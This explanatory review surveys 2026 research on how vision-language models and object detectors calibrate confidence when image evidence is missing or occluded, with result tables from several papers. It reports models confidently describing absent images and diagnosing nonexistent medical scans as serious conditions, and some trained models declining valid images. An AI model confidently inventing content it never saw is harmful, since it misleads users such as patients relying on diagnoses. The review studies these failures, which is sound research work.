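*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested leading models of late 2025, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, on 200 questions about images that were not attached. On average, the models described the missing image without expressing any doubt more than 60% of the time. With the extra instructions common in benchmark tests, most models did so 90% to 100% of the time.

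They also ran standard benchmarks without the images. The accuracies below for three of them come from the paper's counts of correct answers:

| Benchmark | Guessing | GPT-5.1: no image | GPT-5.1: with image | Gemini 3 Pro: no image | Gemini 3 Pro: with image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA (microscopy) | 20% | 43.8% | 61.5% | 32.1% | 68.8% |
| MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) | 20% | 43.9% | 65.5% | 37.9% | 77.8% |
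| MMMU-Pro (college subjects) | 25% | 47.9% | 76.0% | 44.6% | 81.0% |

Asadi and colleagues report that, without the images, models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average over six benchmarks. On these three benchmarks, GPT-5.1 kept about two thirds and Gemini 3 Pro about half, which still put both well above guessing. The questions and answer options therefore contain evidence about the correct answers, and a confidence of about 44% would be right for GPT-5.1 on the medical questions.

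When the prompt told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked it to guess, its accuracy fell on all three benchmarks. An ideal model would be just as accurate with this instruction as without it, because the text contains the same clues. Making a model acknowledge a missing image can make it worse at using the clues in the text.

Asking the same question repeatedly can reveal uncertainty that a single answer doesn't show. The team asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose nonexistent medical images 200 times for each image type. The answers included "normal" and refusals, but also many serious conditions, such as heart attacks and skin cancer. This spread suggests that the input didn't determine the diagnosis. Repetition might not reveal uncertainty about the banana's color, though, because the model might answer "yellow" every time.

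A model's confidence can depend on the form of its input as well as on the evidence the input contains. *Bridging the Missing-Modality Gap* (2026) replaced photographs with detailed written descriptions, and the models became severely overconfident. Giving one of them, LLaVA, new pictures generated from the descriptions partly restored its calibration. A generated picture contains no more evidence about the original photograph than the description does, so the improvement must have come from giving the model an image. Similarly, an ordinary classifier's output changes with the fill used for erased areas.

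### Hiding what the question asks about

*Evidence-Order Calibration for Selective Visual Reasoning under Progressive Loss of Question-Critical Evidence* (Muhamath, 2026) came closest to the erasure tests described earlier. In each image, a grey rectangle grew in four steps until it covered the object that the question depended on. The test used 176 questions and one small model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B.

When grey rectangles covered the relevant part of the image, accuracy fell from 64.2% to 35.8%. The model's confidence, measured as the geometric mean of its token probabilities, fell by less, from about 0.73 to 0.57. Rectangles of the same size elsewhere in the image lowered accuracy by only 0.6 percentage points and left confidence almost unchanged, so the model responded mainly to the loss of relevant evidence and not to the grey itself.

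For individual images, however, confidence rose in 44% of the steps, and 92% of the image series had at least one rise. The 92% figure overstates the problem, because 94% of the series would have a rise if each of the four steps were a coin toss. Some rises may also be justified, since covering part of an object can remove a misleading cue. Token probability still separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.77.

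Du, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Perception, Confidence and Accuracy in MLLMs*, found a weaker response in the larger Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on maths problems with pictures. Their score is also based on token probabilities, but it covers the whole written solution. Much of a solution is routine text that depends little on the picture, which may be why the score moved so little. They then trained the model on pairs of clean and noisy images, with a reward for being less confident on the noisy one:

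| Model | Change in confidence score under occlusion | Calibration error under occlusion |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | −0.24 | 66.2% |
| After training | −1.13 | 65.1% |

After training, the score was almost five times as sensitive to image damage, but calibration hardly improved. Rewarding a large drop in confidence teaches the model to react to damage, but not how far its confidence should fall.

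Another approach is to let the model choose "cannot determine". Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Isn't Knowing*, rendered 3D rooms where furniture partly or completely hid an object, then asked models about its position, depth, size and visibility. They kept questions about partly hidden objects only if a person could still answer them. "Cannot determine" was the right choice if less than 5% of the object was visible and the question required seeing it.

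| Model | Right on answerable questions | "Cannot determine" on unanswerable ones |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 32.3% | 23.3% |
| GPT-4o | 43.7% | 63.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 66.2% | 8.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.0% | 21.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.8% | 49.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 63.3% | 51.4% |

GPT-5.4 declined to answer slightly less often than random choice would. The models did well on questions about whether the object was visible, so they could often detect that something was hidden, but they still answered questions about it. Newer GPT and Gemini models had appeared by late 2026, so these results may not apply to current ones.

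A prompt telling GPT-5-mini to check visibility before answering raised its correct refusals from 8.4% to 30.4%, but lowered its accuracy on answerable questions from 66.2% to 54.7%. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the prompt helps only when more than about a third of the questions are unanswerable. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-VL-7B on similar scenes improved both figures, so the trade-off can be avoided.

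The test may be too strict in some cases. If a wardrobe hides a sofa and the question is whether the sofa is larger than a visible lamp, "cannot determine" counts as the right answer, although anyone who knew the sofa was there could answer with some confidence.

Sometimes the visible part of an image is enough to determine the answer. In Pothiraj, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues' *CAPTURE* (2025), a black box covers part of a regular pattern, such as rows of bottle caps, and the model has to count all the objects as if the pattern continued behind the box. People counted almost perfectly. GPT-4o's error on simple drawn patterns rose from 5.9% without the box to 9.7% with it, and the average error for four models rose from 9.3% to 14.2%.

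In one photograph of 19 bottle caps, GPT-4o counted 18 visible caps, added 5 hidden ones and answered 23. A correct count would have justified high confidence, so a model that declined to answer whenever it saw a black box would also fail this test. Pothiraj and colleagues measured counting errors but not confidence, and the four models they tested are all from 2024.

### Detectors that search for a named object

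Some robots use a language-guided detector, which takes a phrase such as "soup can" and returns a box around the best match with a confidence score. In contrast to the method for visual grounding discussed earlier, which estimates uncertainty from outside the model, this score comes from the detector itself. He (2026), in *Detector Confidence Signals Presence Rather Than Occlusion in Cluttered Manipulation*, tested whether it falls when other groceries hide the target. A simulator supplied the true number of visible target pixels, and the target counted as visible if there were at least 40. For Grounding DINO, the results were:

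| Objects in front of the target | Scenes with the target visible | Mean confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100% | 0.40 |
| 6 | 100% | 0.39 |
| 9 | 67% | 0.39 |
| 12 | 12% | 0.40 |

For individual targets, the correlation between visibility and Grounding DINO's confidence ranged from −0.22 to +0.21. Another detector, OWLv2, did better: its average score fell from 0.12 to 0.04, and its scores separated visible targets from hidden ones with an AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.50 (chance) for Grounding DINO. A third detector, SAM 3, also had an AUROC at chance.

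Under heavy occlusion, Grounding DINO's confident boxes were all on similar objects nearby, not on the intended target. A high score can be reasonable as a measure of whether any soup can is present, but it doesn't indicate whether a particular can is visible. A robot that moves its camera only when confidence is low would therefore leave it in place in most of these scenes, even though He found a camera angle that revealed the target in every one.

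The same confusion occurred in real video. When the tracked object was mostly hidden, the detector still reported a match in 99% of frames, and 94% of those matches missed the object.

### Training models to decline

Some models seem to contain information about missing evidence that their answers don't express. *TRAPSBench* (2026) found this on synthetic physics videos, where models encoded the need to abstain but did not act on it. Khanmohammadi and colleagues use such internal information directly. They train a small separate network, called a probe, to predict from a VLM's internal values whether its answer will be correct. For correct answers, an extra penalty applies unless the probe's confidence with the real image, $\hat p_{\text{real}}$, exceeds its confidence with an all-black one, $\hat p_{\text{black}}$, by a margin $\gamma$:

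$$\max\big(0,\; \gamma - (\hat p_{\text{real}} - \hat p_{\text{black}})\big) .$$

Averaged over five open models, the probe had a calibration error of 7.1% and separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.79. The main tests used real images, so they don't measure how it performs when part of an image is missing. The penalty could also be too harsh on questions that can be answered from the text alone, because confidence on those should be the same with a black image.

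*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) trains models to answer when they receive the right image and to decline when they receive a blank or unrelated one. Across ten base models, the share of these invalid images that still got an answer fell from 45–88% to 3–18%. The trained models never answered questions about blank images. The remaining failures involved plausible images of the wrong subject, such as a different patient's scan. The models also declined some valid images.

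A blank image is the easiest case to recognise, and the models had trained on blank images. A photograph with one important region missing is harder, because the right response depends on the question. *Out of Sight, Not Out of Clues* (2026) notes that studies of abstention usually score it as a choice between answering and declining. If a smeared image is 75% likely to show a frog and 25% likely to show a toad, the model should report those probabilities, which neither choice allows.
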